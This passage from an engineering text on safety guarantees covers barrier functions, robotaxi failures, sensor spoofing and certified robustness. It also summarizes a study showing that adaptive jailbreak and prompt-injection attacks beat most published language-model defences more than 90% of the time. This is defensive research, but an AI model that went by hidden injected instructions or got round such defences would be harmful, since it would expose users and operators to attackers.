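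Neither a penalty nor a threshold helps if the world changes within the support, the region of situations and actions that the data cover. Suppose the log contains thousands of cases in which a car braked fully from 90 km/h with another driver 30 metres behind. Each time, the driver behind reacted within a second and stopped safely, so the networks agree and u is tiny. After a year of following smooth, predictable fleet cars, drivers pay less attention and take a second and a half to react. They cover 37.5 metres before braking and hit the car in front. The speed, the gap and the action are the same as in the log, so u does not change. The operator could discover the change in drivers only from new records of how people drive behind the fleet.

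## Keeping a system inside its valid region

The operator can sometimes prevent a condition from changing, rather than wait to detect the change in new records. Control engineers treat the operating domain as a region in the space of possible states and ask whether some controller can keep the system in that region forever. If so, that controller keeps the conditions that define the region true.

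### A car that must stop before its map ends

Suppose a fleet car's guarantee covers only mapped roads, and the car is driving at 20 metres per second towards the end of its map. Its state is its speed v and the remaining distance s. If its maximum deceleration is a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 40 metres when a is 5 m/s². If s is only 10 metres at that speed, the car is still on the map, but no action can keep it there.

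A system can be inside a region without being able to stay there. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) calls a set of states forward invariant under a given controller if the system never leaves the set once inside. It calls the set controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted control keeps the system inside. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the viability kernel, which is the largest safe set, as the set of all states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A system that has left the kernel may not have failed yet, but it will fail within a finite time whatever it does.

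For the car, the kernel is

s ≥ v²/(2a).

The kernel depends on how well the tyres grip. On ice, with a = 2 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop. A car with 60 metres left at that speed is safe on a dry road, but if the road freezes at that moment, the car is outside the kernel, even though its position and speed haven't changed. It will stop 40 metres past the end of the map. An operator who thinks ice could form without warning has to use the smaller kernel for ice everywhere, which limits a car with 40 metres left to 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h.

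### A filter on the planner's actions

In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when the system's motion never points outwards at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe how engineers turned this result into a test for individual actions. They choose a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, at every state x, some permitted input u satisfies

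ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = κh. Then h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−κt), so it can approach zero but never fall below it.

For the car, let h = s − v²/(2a), the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The distance s shrinks at rate v, and braking at u reduces the speed at rate u, so

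ḣ = −v + vu/a = −v(1 − u/a).

Full braking (u = a) makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero. A permitted action therefore always exists, and h is a valid barrier function on the kernel. Solving the condition for u gives the least braking that is allowed:

u ≥ a(1 − κh/v).

A safety filter between the planner and the brakes enforces this inequality. It leaves the planner's action unchanged if the action satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does. When a system has several inputs, the filter finds this action by minimizing ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to the barrier condition, which a computer can usually do in real time. The table shows the result for the car at 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and κ = 0.5 per second.

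| Distance left | Spare distance h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | acceleration of at most 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | no acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | full braking, 5 m/s² |

If the planner commands braking of 1 m/s² with 60 metres left, the filter raises it to 2.5 m/s². A larger κ would delay the filter's intervention and require harder braking at the end. Some earlier versions of the method required ḣ ≥ 0 at every state. That condition would force the car to brake fully even with a kilometre to go, because any other action reduces its spare distance.

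Only the sign of h has a fixed meaning, so it is a mistake to use its value as a safety score. Lin and colleagues prove that one can change the value and slope of h as one likes at any finite number of states inside the set, and still find a new α for which h is a valid barrier function for the same set.

### When no barrier function exists

A designer might overlook speed and define the safe set as s ≥ 0, every position on the map. Lin and colleagues prove that if a set is not controlled invariant, no function that represents it can be a barrier function, so adjusting the function or κ cannot help. They simulated a robot that had to stay within a strip, with a filter that used only its position limits. Eventually no permitted action satisfied the filter. Doubling κ at that moment restored a solution only briefly, and the robot left the strip. Given its initial state, even braking fully from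 the start could not have kept it inside. They fixed the problem by including stopping distance in the definition of the safe set, as in the car's kernel.

They also propose measuring how much control a set requires by the smallest factor by which the actuators' strength must be multiplied to keep the system from leaving the set at any point on its boundary. A set is controlled invariant exactly when this factor is at most 1. For the car's dry-road kernel, the factor is 1 on a dry road and 5/2 = 2.5 on ice. For the set s ≥ 0, it is infinite, because a car that is still moving when it reaches the end of the map will cross it, however strong its brakes.

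Even when a set is controlled invariant, there may be no continuous controller that keeps the system inside it. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) gives the example of a point that must stay in a disc of radius 1. The point drifts outwards at a speed equal to its distance from the centre. The controller can push it in any direction, but always with a strength of exactly 1. At the rim, only a push straight towards the centre keeps the point in the disc. No continuous choice of directions over the whole disc points to the centre everywhere on the rim, so every safe controller has to switch direction abruptly somewhere, even though 1 − |x|² is a barrier function here. This matters because many proofs and control methods assume a continuous controller.

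Their other example is a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes. If nothing disturbs it, it can stay in any set of orientations by holding still. But if the set is shaped like a solid ball, its boundary contains a point where only a turn about the third axis leads straight back inside. The slightest outward push there takes the satellite out of the set, and no barrier function can satisfy the condition with any margin. Tests of this kind can rule out a proposed safe set before anyone searches for a barrier function, but passing them doesn't prove that one exists.

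### Disturbances and opponents

The car's kernel assumes that the brakes do exactly what the model predicts. To relax this assumption, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, treat the disturbance w as an opponent in a two-player game. The controller tries to keep the system in the set and the opponent tries to drive it out. The opponent can react to the controller's present input, but the controller doesn't know what the opponent is doing at that moment. The barrier condition becomes

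max over u of min over w of [∇h(x) · f(x, u, w)] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where f gives the system's motion and ∇h is the slope of h. If wind, slopes and patchy grip can together take away up to 1 m/s² of the car's braking, the worst case is 4 m/s², and the kernel at 20 m/s begins at 50 metres instead of 40.

The opponent can also be another driver. Suppose a fleet car follows a vehicle that can brake at up to 8 m/s², and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The vehicle in front can stop in 25 metres and the fleet car in 40, so the fleet car needs a gap of at least 15 metres, plus whatever distance it covers before reacting. To calculate this gap, we need a limit on how hard the other driver can brake, but no prediction of when or why they will. Worst-case kernels are therefore useful against attackers, whose choices have no stable probabilities. However, the kernel shrinks as the opponent becomes more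 powerful, and may eventually be empty.

A disturbance may also be larger than the model allows. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) calls a set input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set stays invariant under disturbances to the input, and the difference between the two sets shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. The car behaves this way. If its brakes are 0.1 m/s² weaker than the model assumes, full braking from 40 metres takes it 0.8 metres past the end of the map. If they are 1 m/s² weaker, it goes 10 metres past.

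Some controllers that are safe without disturbances lack this property. Kolathaya and Ames consider the system

ẋ = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2.

With u = 0, a positive x decays, so the limit holds. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input when x is 2, x grows without bound. The controller u = −x² prevents this. A disturbance of size w can then raise x no higher than 2 + w²/4, which is 2.25 when w is 1. A designer who knows this bound can move the nominal limit inwards by w²/4.

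### How engineers compute kernels

The car's kernel has a simple formula, but the kernels of most systems don't. The standard numerical approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the opponent can force a failure. The remaining states form the worst-case kernel. Computers usually do this on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable and eight bytes per point, five variables take 80 gigabytes and six take 8 terabytes, so a plain grid becomes impractical at about that point. A fleet car that tracks 20 vehicles has at least 40 variables, a position and a speed for each vehicle.

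Safari and Hoagg (2026) write in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* that Hamilton–Jacobi methods and sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomial barrier functions, both work only for low-dimensional systems or restricted dynamics. A common alternative is to compute only part of the kernel. The designer picks a small set in which a backup controller can keep the system forever, such as standing still on the road. Any state from which the backup controller reaches that set without failing is then safe, and simulating the controller is enough to check this. This method recovers the whole kernel for the car, where the backup controller is full braking, but it can miss much of the kernel for other systems because a fixed backup controller may fail from states where another controller could reach safety.

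Safari and Hoagg reduce this loss by planning a sequence of future actions that ends with the system in the backup set. They prove that their method always finds a permitted action if the designer knows a backup set. In 100 trials with a wheeled robot among obstacles, the method had no safety violations and reached the robot's goal more often than three other methods.

Neural networks can represent barrier functions with many more variables than a grid can handle. Choi and colleagues prove that any smooth function that satisfies a certain inequality everywhere is a valid barrier function, and they train networks to satisfy it. But training checks the inequality at only a sample of states, and the guarantee requires it to hold at every state. Until someone verifies that it does, the learned function isn't known to be valid. If a network learned a braking rate of 5.5 m/s² instead of 5, for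 example, it would let the car wait to brake until 36.4 metres from the end of the map, and the car would stop 3.6 metres past the end. Lin and colleagues warn against safety claims based on unverified functions and note that verification is difficult.

Designers also commonly train a policy with a large penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that, if rewards are bounded and the dynamics meet mild conditions, any sufficiently large finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever that is possible. However, designers often can't calculate how large the penalty must be, and the proof covers optimal policies, which training only approximates.

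### Which operating conditions a fleet can maintain

The fleet can make a condition in the operator's safety proof invariant only if the model includes the condition, the fleet has enough control over it to hold it at the limit, and the fleet can measure it accurately and in time. A filter that acts on false measurements can drive the system out of its safe set. Invariance makes the system itself responsible for maintaining an assumption, whereas non-conflicting synthesis only ensures that others can still satisfy it.

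**Traffic density** partly meets these requirements. The fleet's proof allows up to 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane, or 100 on a one-kilometre stretch with four lanes (averaging over the whole kilometre for simplicity). At 90 km/h a vehicle crosses the stretch in 40 seconds, so when 100 vehicles are on it, 150 leave each minute. If 130 other vehicles enter each minute, the fleet can add up to 20 without exceeding the limit. If 160 enter, the density will exceed the limit even if the fleet sends no cars. The set of densities within the limit is therefore controlled invariant only while other traffic stays at or below 150 vehicles a minute. If traffic slows to 60 km/h, only 100 vehicles leave each minute, and this threshold falls to 100.

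The software must also count the fleet cars that have passed the last exit before the stretch, because it can no longer divert them. These cars matter for the same reason speed does in the braking example. A controller that uses only the present density will start diverting cars too late. Diverted cars also raise the density on other roads, so the model has to include those roads.

Frost is measurable and easy to include in a model, but the fleet can't control it, so the set of states where the road is not frozen can never be invariant. The operator can instead require that either the road is not frozen or the car is parked. A moving car is then in the kernel only if the warning is long enough for it to park before the frost arrives.

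In the braking example, a car with 60 metres left needs 1.7 seconds' warning of ice. Braking fully on the dry road for that long slows it to about 11.5 m/s with 33 metres left when the ice forms, which is just inside the kernel for ice. A fleet needs far more warning. If the depots can take in ten cars a minute, bringing in 500 cars takes 50 minutes, so the operator has to start before the weather causes any problems.

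Waymo paused its San Francisco robotaxi service too late in one storm and earlier for the next. On 18 November 2026 it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. But *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had trouble on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo paused all service in the city from 4 a.m., according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026).

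### When stopping disturbs everyone else

Leaving the operating domain can make conditions worse for other people. An automated car that is unsure what to do generally stops and asks remote staff for help. This is a sensible fallback for one car on a quiet street, but many cars did it at once in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights.

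Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. The company points out that this count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't measure how much the cars disturbed traffic. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

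*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency thinks its staff reported only some of the incidents because they were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The evidence therefore establishes that stopped cars delayed emergency services in specific cases, but not how much of the city's gridlock they caused.

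The fallback depended on remote staff answering quickly, and the fleet sent too many requests for them to do so. If staff can answer 25 requests a minute and the cars send 30, 300 requests are waiting after an hour. As with traffic density, a separate proof for each car would not reveal this problem. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also argues for a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. The stricter definition would exclude pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not pause.

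In Fortune (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. The timing of reports to the city supports an earlier suspension. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because the suspension did not immediately clear the cars from the streets.

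Waymo has since improved its measurement by adding an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests to remote staff. Both changes address the cause. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also agreed with city officials that it relies too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars. But Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's new rules to address. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet. The delayed ambulance is a good argument for the city's position, since a larger fleet could block more streets in a larger emergency.

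Even a stationary car may not be able to stay safe indefinitely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how idling robotaxis ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours during the gridlock around the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor then called for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies. A kernel for a whole fleet would have to account for battery charge, free parking space and the backlog of requests to remote staff. Each car would have to leave while it still had enough charge to reach a depot through the traffic created by the other departing cars.

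## Adversaries who make an assumed condition false

The power cut that stopped San Francisco's robotaxis was unplanned, but some people stop them on purpose, and a low failure rate gives much less assurance against those people. Suppose one kilometre of motorway in 10,000 has a slippery patch, and a fleet car has to brake fully on one kilometre in 1,000. If the two are independent, a car brakes fully on a slippery patch about once in ten million kilometres. Someone who pours oil on the road just behind a queue of stationary traffic makes every arriving car brake fully on a slippery patch.

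Tests and accident records estimate how often a system fails, on average, under conditions that occur by chance. An attacker chooses the conditions, so the worst case matters instead. Even if the system fails only once in a million times on average, an attacker who can find and create a condition that makes it fail will succeed every time. An attacker who can't find such a condition directly can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one works.

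A guarantee against attackers therefore has to specify a set of possible actions and cover all of them, as worst-case kernels do. The attacker can then look for an action outside the set.

### Acting outside a certified radius

An adversary can usually find a change to an image that is too small for people to see but makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Certified robustness is a guarantee that the answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier, however large.

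The method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, and p is above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one value from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1. Changing 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels comes to about the same.

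The proof works because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered one, so the classifier can't treat the two groups too differently. After a change of size d, the top answer's probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, this is 63% for a change of 1, 50% for a change of 1.16 and 25% for a change of 1.5. Below 50%, another answer may be the most probable. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone, because for every change larger than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

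Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 requires the network to give the same answer on 688 noisy copies. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong even if nobody attacks.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An earlier method it compares against reached 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method treats the network as roughly linear near each image, which makes certification nearly ten times faster but seems to add another assumption.

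These radii also use a different distance, the plain sum of the changes. By that measure, changing 1,000 values by 8 levels each has size 31, far outside a radius of 3, although the same change lies within Cohen and colleagues' radius of 1.16. The percentages are reassuring only if attackers make changes that are small by this measure.

Attackers have no reason to keep their changes within the size a guarantee assumes. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes the real scene, and can easily alter 1,000 pixel values by 100 levels each. That is a change of about 12 in Cohen and colleagues' measure, the Euclidean distance between images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Even harmless changes can be large. If a camera image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, and neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel is a change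 of about 19, though it looks the same to a person.

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes these certificates as guarantees for additive changes, where the attacker adds something to each input value. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) surveys certificates for other transformations, including rotation and translation. Each certificate covers only the kind of change it was built for, so an attacker who combines two kinds may make a change that neither certificate covers.

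### Correct software on disturbed hardware

A proof about software can fail if someone changes the machine that runs it. An operating system kernel controls a computer's memory and keeps programs apart. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, has a machine-checked proof that extends to its C code and, on some processors, to its binary code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. The hardware must work as the model predicts, nobody may have tampered with it, and it must run within its operating conditions. The proof also relies on about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. If a chip is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

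Cosmic rays come from outside the system, but software can also disturb the hardware. In an effect called Rowhammer, repeated accesses to one row of a memory chip flip bits in nearby rows. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, by Berger and Naseredini, sets out to model this effect formally. Each access is an ordinary read or write, but together they break an assumption behind nearly all reasoning about programs, which is that using one memory location leaves the others unchanged. If a flipped bit belongs to the kernel's own data, the kernel may do something that its proof rules out, even though every line of its code is correct.

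Random bit flips are a poor guide to this risk. Eight gigabytes of memory hold 64 billion bits, so if 1,000 of them are critical, a random flip has a one in 64 million chance of hitting one. But an attacker using Rowhammer can try repeatedly and partly choose where the flips occur, because they occur near the memory rows that the attacker's program accesses.

Designers can sometimes replace an assumption with a proof. The seL4 proof assumes, for example, that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. Engineers can verify the software that controls such a device, or enclose it in a verified component that checks what it does. Other assumptions are harder to remove. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. seL4 states that this is false, because the model leaves out timing. An attacker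 may therefore learn a secret from how long an operation takes without contradicting the proof.

seL4 argues that a complete list of assumptions is an advantage, because people can check a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is right, and publishing the list is better than leaving the assumptions unstated. But an attacker can use the same list to decide where to start.

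### People who block robotaxis

Stopping an automated car takes no technical knowledge. In July 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that a group called Safe Street Rebel was disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. According to LAist's *Armed With Traffic Cones, Protesters Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars*, the group did this dozens of times within a few months to protest the use of the city as a testing ground. A car with a cone on it flashed its lights and stayed still until somebody removed the cone. Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why this worked.

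Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who has studied open-source driving software, told NPR that such software can be extremely conservative because a collision would be so serious. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) tested three open-source planners for this weakness, assuming an attacker who can only place harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes dumped off the road. It found nine previously unknown ways to make the planners stop driving normally.

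A car that stops for a cone still meets a specification that forbids collisions. But its fallback relies on a stationary car being safe, and an attacker can make that condition false too. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo car in San Francisco for about six minutes and threatened to kill the three passengers. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away while somebody stood near it. The company called the event a "rare occurrence". *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) recounts that in May another passenger sat in an immobilized car for about ten minutes while two people shattered the windscreen.

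Passengers disagree about how bad this is. The New York Times, which first published The Star's article, also interviewed a man whose car had been surrounded by five people on e-bikes in Los Angeles. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

SFist (2026) asks whether the car should have driven off in January even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. A rule that allowed this would need a very accurate attack detector. Suppose one in 100,000 stops for a nearby person is caused by an attack, and the detector recognises 99% of attacks but raises an alarm at 0.1% of innocent stops. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. That is tolerable if the alarm calls a member of staff, but not if it makes the car push past whoever is in front of it.

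Waymo's known responses to attacks on its cars mostly rely on the law or on withdrawing the cars. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had stopped service in downtown Los Angeles after people smashed and burned several of its cars during protests. In 2024, the company sued two people over alleged attacks. According to The Independent, it sought about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages from one of them, a woman accused of slashing the tyres of 19 cars.

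The law may not cover someone who obstructs a car without damaging it. Since September 2026, when Waymo launched its service in Denver, one man has reportedly stopped its cars with traffic cones and his own car and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports about 30 incidents. Police have photographs of him and have identified the car. But the district attorney's office found no crime because it saw no damage, while Waymo said it had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, adds that officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him.

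### Tests against attackers who adapt

Developers often measure a defence's average performance against a fixed set of known attacks, none of which was designed for that defence. Real attackers can study the defence first and tailor their attacks to it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful material, and others to stop hidden instructions in a document or web page from taking over the model. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using feedback from earlier attempts, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

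Two defences that reinforce the user's instructions had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. A defence that trains the model on examples of attacks let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adapted ones. Of the four separate detectors, three failed against more than 90% of adapted attacks and the fourth failed against 71%. One defence depended on a hidden test, and attacks beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the test and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

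The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the participants together broke every defence, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Some automated attacks had help that a real attacker may lack, such as the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers did not tightly limit computing power. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the original near-zero rates were very poor predictions of what a determined attacker could do.

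*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the results of fixed attacks with a certificate. In every test, the share of correct answers that survived the attacks was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious statistical bound based on only 200 noisy samples. That is plausible, because even 200 identical answers show only that p is at least 0.966 at 99.9% confidence. However, the researchers designed the attacks against a different model, so a better attacker might close part of the gap. They rightly call the test a consistency check that can't replace the guarantee, since the certificate also covers attacks within its radius that nobody has invented yet.

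### Enlarging the set, protecting the condition or stopping

A designer can make the guarantee cover more conditions, but this reduces performance even when nobody attacks. In Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adding more noise to the images allowed a larger radius but made them harder to recognise.

| Radius | Best noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
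|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The fleet faces the same choice on the motorway. To allow for oil anywhere, the operator would have to limit the cars to about 80 km/h at all times. For a friction coefficient of 0.1, about that of ice, the limit would be 48 km/h. Even at that speed, the guarantee doesn't cover somebody who pushes an obstacle into the lane ten metres ahead. Enlarging the set works best when physics limits what an attacker can do, as it limits how hard another car can brake.

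Making the condition physically hard to change reduces the system's performance less, and it suits places that the operator controls. Memory with error correction can repair some flipped bits, and a locked room keeps strangers away from a server. But each protection has its own assumption. Error correction fails if more bits flip at once than the code can correct, and a locked room doesn't help if someone with a key is dishonest. A fence along a motorway might keep out people with oil, though not those who drive in. City streets have to stay open to the public, so barriers can't keep out people with traffic cones. Lawsuits and fines can discourage them, but only if they expect to be identified and penalized in court.

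The remaining option is to detect the change and stop. This prevents many crashes, and it requires noticing that a condition has failed but not predicting how the attack works. It fails when the attacker wants the car to stop. Suppose 20 protesters each block one fleet car every five minutes, and each car waits half an hour for somebody to free it. They block 240 cars an hour, so about 120 of the 500 cars are out of service at any time. Freeing each car within ten minutes would cut that number to 40. The operator should therefore judge a fallback by what happens when somebody triggers it repeatedly, and include the passengers' safety in the specification. The car can also stop too late, as with the oil, or not at all if an attacker has fed its sensors false signals.

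## Sensor spoofing and false readings of the operating domain

Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals so that the system misjudges its situation. An attacker can do this to a car without changing the road. A system can check whether it is inside its operating domain only through its sensors, so spoofing can cause two kinds of error. The system may fail to detect that it is outside its domain and continue without a valid guarantee. It may also wrongly register that it is outside and stop or swerve for no reason.

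Suppose a fleet car at 20 m/s has 40 metres of map left, exactly its stopping distance on a dry road. If a false signal adds 30 metres to its reading of the distance left, the car brakes too late and stops 30 metres past the end of the map. If the false signal instead makes the car register a position beyond the end of the map, it stops in moving traffic on a road that its guarantee covers.

### Satellite navigation

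Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Jamming is easy to notice because the receiver loses its position, whereas spoofing gives the receiver a wrong position.

According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The figures count different things, but the gap suggests that official records omit many incidents.

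Ships have the same problem. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and the maritime analysis firm Windward blamed GPS interference. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that made radio calls late on 29 January 2026 as they approached the port of Long Beach.

On 9 November 2026, interference disrupted Dutch aviation, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) identifies a Russian naval ship as the likely source. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, an unsigned reconstruction, estimates that about 80 aircraft lost GPS within 19 minutes. Martinsen's *140 fly ramt af jamming* (2026) reports that jamming centred on a Russian warship affected 140 aircraft between Denmark and Britain. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in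 two big November waves* (2026) reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for interference over Stockholm too, while an analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracker.

A widely used daily map of GPS interference showed nothing unusual for 9 November. The attack lasted 19 minutes, or 1.3% of the day, so an operator who relies on daily averages could miss it even though it affected every aircraft in the area.

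### False objects for cameras and lidar

Researchers have also made automated cars mistake images for real objects. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi et al., 2020) showed that a Tesla's driver assistance could brake unnecessarily for a projected image of a person or for a stop sign that appeared for about half a second in a video advertisement.

Removing a real object from the sensor data is more dangerous. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and other laser light can interfere with it. Most early attacks worked only in controlled settings, at low speed and short range. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Sato et al., 2025) reports tests on a vehicle moving at 60 km/h, with the attacking equipment up to 110 metres away. In at least 96% of attempts, the attack hid an obstacle from the lidar until the vehicle was too close to brake in time. The attack takes far more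 skill than placing a traffic cone because the equipment must track the moving sensor precisely.

### Verified advice from false positions

Aviation offers a clear comparison between a proof and an attack on its inputs. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice using a large table of scores.

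Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved which ACAS X advisories are safe in which situations. An advisory is safe if the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot obeys within a set delay and accelerates at no less than a set rate.

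Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot starts after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, so gaining 100 feet takes another 5.6 seconds. For the aircraft to gain that height before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally, the advisory must come while the intruder is still about 9,000 feet away. If the measured distance is 3,000 feet too long, the advisory comes at 6,000 feet instead, and the aircraft will have climbed only 14 feet by the time the intruder is that close.

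Jeannin and colleagues compared the proved conditions with the advice that an ACAS X table gave in 648 billion situations. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, 32 million to 899 million entries failed the conditions when another advisory would have met them. Not all of these entries are dangerous, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison assumes an "omniscient observer" who knows the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

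Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the intruder as an opponent who can change course or vertical speed within limits, and prove that the pilot still has a safe response. The limits are needed because escape from a more agile aircraft can't be guaranteed. The proofs assume that the opponent is flying a real aircraft, so they don't cover an attacker who makes the system detect an aircraft that isn't there.

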